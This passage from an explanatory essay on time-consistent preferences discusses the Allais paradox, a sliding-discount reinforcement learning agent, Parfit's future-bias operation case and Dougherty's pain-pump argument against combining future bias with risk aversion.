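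The limit is hard to apply when reasonable people disagree about what matters. The best-known case is the Allais paradox, in which a person chooses between two lotteries with 100 numbered tickets, and then between two others.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair, risky | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| First pair, safe | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Second pair, risky | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
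| Second pair, safe | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

People tend to choose the safe lottery in the first pair and the risky one in the second. Within each pair, tickets 35 to 100 pay the same in both lotteries, so they don't affect which lottery has the higher expected utility. The rest of the table is identical for the two pairs, so expected utility theory requires the same choice in both. A common defence of these choices is that winning nothing is worse in the first pair, because the person could have had $2,400 for certain and will regret turning it down. If the outcome includes the regret, the two choices are compatible.

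Suppose the organisers first announce whether the ticket is above 34, and the person chooses only if it isn't. In either pair, the choice is between $2,400 for certain and 33 chances in 34 of $2,500. Someone who had planned to play safe in the first pair and take the risk in the second has to abandon one of these plans, unless they still care what the higher tickets would have paid. Regret can no longer explain the difference, because they could now have $2,400 for certain in both cases. The cases differ only in the risk the person has already escaped. Machina thinks this risk can still matter, and Hammond would object unless it was counted among the consequences. Broome's limit does not settle the question, because it depends on what a rational agent could care about.

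### The sliding agent and the wanderer

Lattimore and Hutter's two-step agent counts only the current reward and the next one. Its rankings at steps 1 and 2 still conflict after dates are added to its histories. The only thing left to add is the step at which the agent ranks them. That step is not an event in either history, so the agent would have to care about which moment is now.

One could instead ignore the agent's rankings and look only at its behaviour. In the stopping problem, it moves on at every step. An agent that gets a reward of 1 for moving on and nothing for stopping would do the same, and that agent is consistent. The earlier proof about the two-step agent concerned its rankings, so it does not rule out a utility function that fits its actions.

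The two agents would behave differently if someone offered them a lock at step 1 that would make them stop at step 2. If the two-step agent expects its later selves to keep moving on, its best option without the lock is to stop immediately for 1/2. With the lock, it would get 2/3, so it would give up as much as 1/6 to have the lock. The wanderer would refuse the lock even if it had to give up nothing.

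A critic could give the two-step agent a new reward for accepting locks. Such a reward can always be found afterwards, but it does not help us predict what the agent will do next, and it may be no simpler than the behaviour it is meant to explain. If an agent sees one of two signals before each of 20 decisions, it might have to act after any of more than two million sequences of signals. A reward function that lists the agent's action after each sequence is just a copy of its policy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions choosing between descriptions of an agent's preferences by balancing fit against simplicity, which would count against such a list.

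### A patient who hopes the operation is over

Broome's limit would rule out the two-step agent's defence if no rational agent could care which moment is now. But most people seem to care. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit describes a case called "My Past or Future Operations". A patient wakes in hospital and can't remember whether they have had their operation. They either had a painful ten-hour operation yesterday or will have a painful one-hour operation later. According to *Pain in the Past and Pleasure in the Future* (Lee, 2020), Parfit claims that people will prefer to have had the long operation yesterday, even though this means nine more hours of pain in their lives. Philosophers call this preference future bias.

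Dougherty adapts the case to show how the preference changes over time. On Monday, a patient learns that they will have either a four-hour operation on Tuesday or a two-hour operation on Thursday. After either operation they will have amnesia for several days. On Monday the patient hopes for the two-hour operation. On Wednesday they don't know whether they have had an operation, and they hope they had the four-hour one. There is a calendar by the bed, so the patient always knows the date.

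Dread does not explain the change. On Wednesday, the patient can't tell which operation they were assigned, so they should be equally afraid in both cases. Any fear they feel that day is also part of the history, so they could have taken it into account on Monday. The patient seems to care whether the pain is before or after the present moment, rather than what date it falls on.

*Future bias in action* traces discussion of this bias to Hume, and credits Arthur Prior with drawing attention to feelings such as relief, which depend on whether an event is past or future. People are relieved that a visit to the dentist is over, not that it falls on a particular date. Parfit used our intuitions about the operations against the theory that each person should aim only to make their own life go as well as possible, because that theory can't explain why it should matter whether the pain is past.

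Another defence is that the bias seems harmless. Nothing the patient does on Wednesday can change whether the operation has already happened. A reinforcement learning agent that simply adds up its rewards can also ignore past ones without harm.

One objection to future bias is that it is arbitrary. *Exploring Arbitrariness Objections to Time Biases* examines whether the same objection applies to near bias, the preference for good things to come sooner, which sliding discounting expresses. If it does, it will be hard to condemn the two-step agent while excusing Parfit's patient. People may also be less biased than Parfit's example suggests. *Memory, Anticipation, and Future Bias* describes two sets of studies suggesting that people give past pains and pleasures some weight, so their future bias is not absolute.

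In *Future-Bias and Practical Reason* (2015), Dougherty argues that the rate at which someone trades pain or pleasure for other goods should not depend on whether the experience is past or future. In a more practical argument from 2011, Dougherty aimed to show that future bias can leave people worse off if they are also averse to risk.

### The pain pump

In this example, the patient has an equal chance of two courses of surgery. The early course involves four hours of pain on Tuesday and one on Thursday. The late course involves three hours on Thursday. The patient is risk-averse and would accept an extra minute of pain on average to bring the two possible totals an hour closer together.

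On Monday, a doctor offers a pill that would shorten Thursday's pain by 29 minutes on the early course and lengthen it by 31 minutes on the late one. The patient takes it. On Wednesday, the doctor offers a second pill that would lengthen Thursday's pain by 30 minutes on the early course and shorten it by 30 minutes on the late one. A patient who takes both pills has one more minute of pain on either course.

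| Pills taken | Total pain, early course | Total pain, late course | Pain left on Wednesday, early course | Pain left on Wednesday, late course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5 h | 3 h | 1 h | 3 h |
| Monday's only | 4 h 31 min | 3 h 31 min | 31 min | 3 h 31 min |
| both | 5 h 1 min | 3 h 1 min | 1 h 1 min | 3 h 1 min |

On Wednesday, a future-biased patient considers only the pain still to come. The second pill narrows the gap between the two possible amounts of remaining pain from three hours to two without changing the average, so the patient takes it. A patient who counted total pain would refuse, because the pill would widen the gap between the two possible totals from one hour to two. Moghimi and colleagues avoid the future-biased patient's mistake by adding a running total to the state.

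Planning ahead does not help the patient. On Monday, a patient who knew they would take the second pill would still want the first, because it would narrow the gap in total pain from three hours to two. Dougherty shows that the patient prefers to take each pill whether or not they take the other, so the patient's Monday and Wednesday selves are in a prisoner's dilemma.

Dougherty considers four ways out:

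1. A rational person can be a pain pump.
2. Future bias and risk aversion are each rational, but not together.
3. Risk aversion of this kind is irrational.
4. Future bias is irrational.

The patient could avoid the loss by binding themselves on Monday to refuse the second pill, but Jones could avoid her loss in the same way. If this defended the patient's preferences, it would also excuse Jones's circular ones. Another defence is that people may change their preferences over time, as when a liberal becomes a conservative. Dougherty replies that the conservative no longer endorses their old views, while the patient endorses both the Monday preference and the Wednesday one.

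*Can We Turn People Into Pain Pumps?* accepts that it is irrational to combine strong risk aversion with future bias. Dougherty finds no decisive reason to choose among the four options, but hesitantly rejects future bias. A future-biased patient who is neutral about risk would refuse the first pill because it adds a minute of pain on average, so the pills alone do not give a reason to reject future bias. But a patient who wants to stay risk-averse has to count past pain when making decisions.

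### When consistency is more than a label

Requiring consistency rules out some behavior only if we decide what counts as part of an outcome before we see how the agent behaves. A designer can do this by writing a reward function, and a person by saying what they care about. We can then check whether the agent ranks the same complete histories the same way whenever it deliberates, and whether it would give something up to restrict its own later choices.

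| Agent | Same ranking at different times? | Would it pay to restrict itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Mother who values a fair toss | yes | no |
| Wanderer | yes | no |
| Two-step agent that expects to keep moving on | no | yes, up to 1/6 |
| Future-biased patient, neutral about risk | no | no |
| Future-biased patient, averse to risk | no | yes, with some extra pain |

The mother changes what she does after the toss, but her ranking of complete histories stays the same. The two-step agent's ranking changes, and no fact about the world explains why. Even if it were reasonable to care which moment is now, the agent's selves would still disagree, so it would still gain from a lock. Broome's question of whether a preference is reasonable is therefore separate from whether the preference is stable.

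Willingness to give something up for restraint is useful evidence, but naive agents and Armstrong's robot show that it can mislead when used alone, so one also has to look at the rankings.

The risk-neutral, future-biased patient is a borderline case. Their ranking of the two operations reverses between Monday and Wednesday, but they never get to choose between them, so the reversal never leads them to abandon a plan. This patient is consistent by the definition used for reinforcement learning agents, which concerns plans, but Dougherty would call their preferences time-inconsistent.
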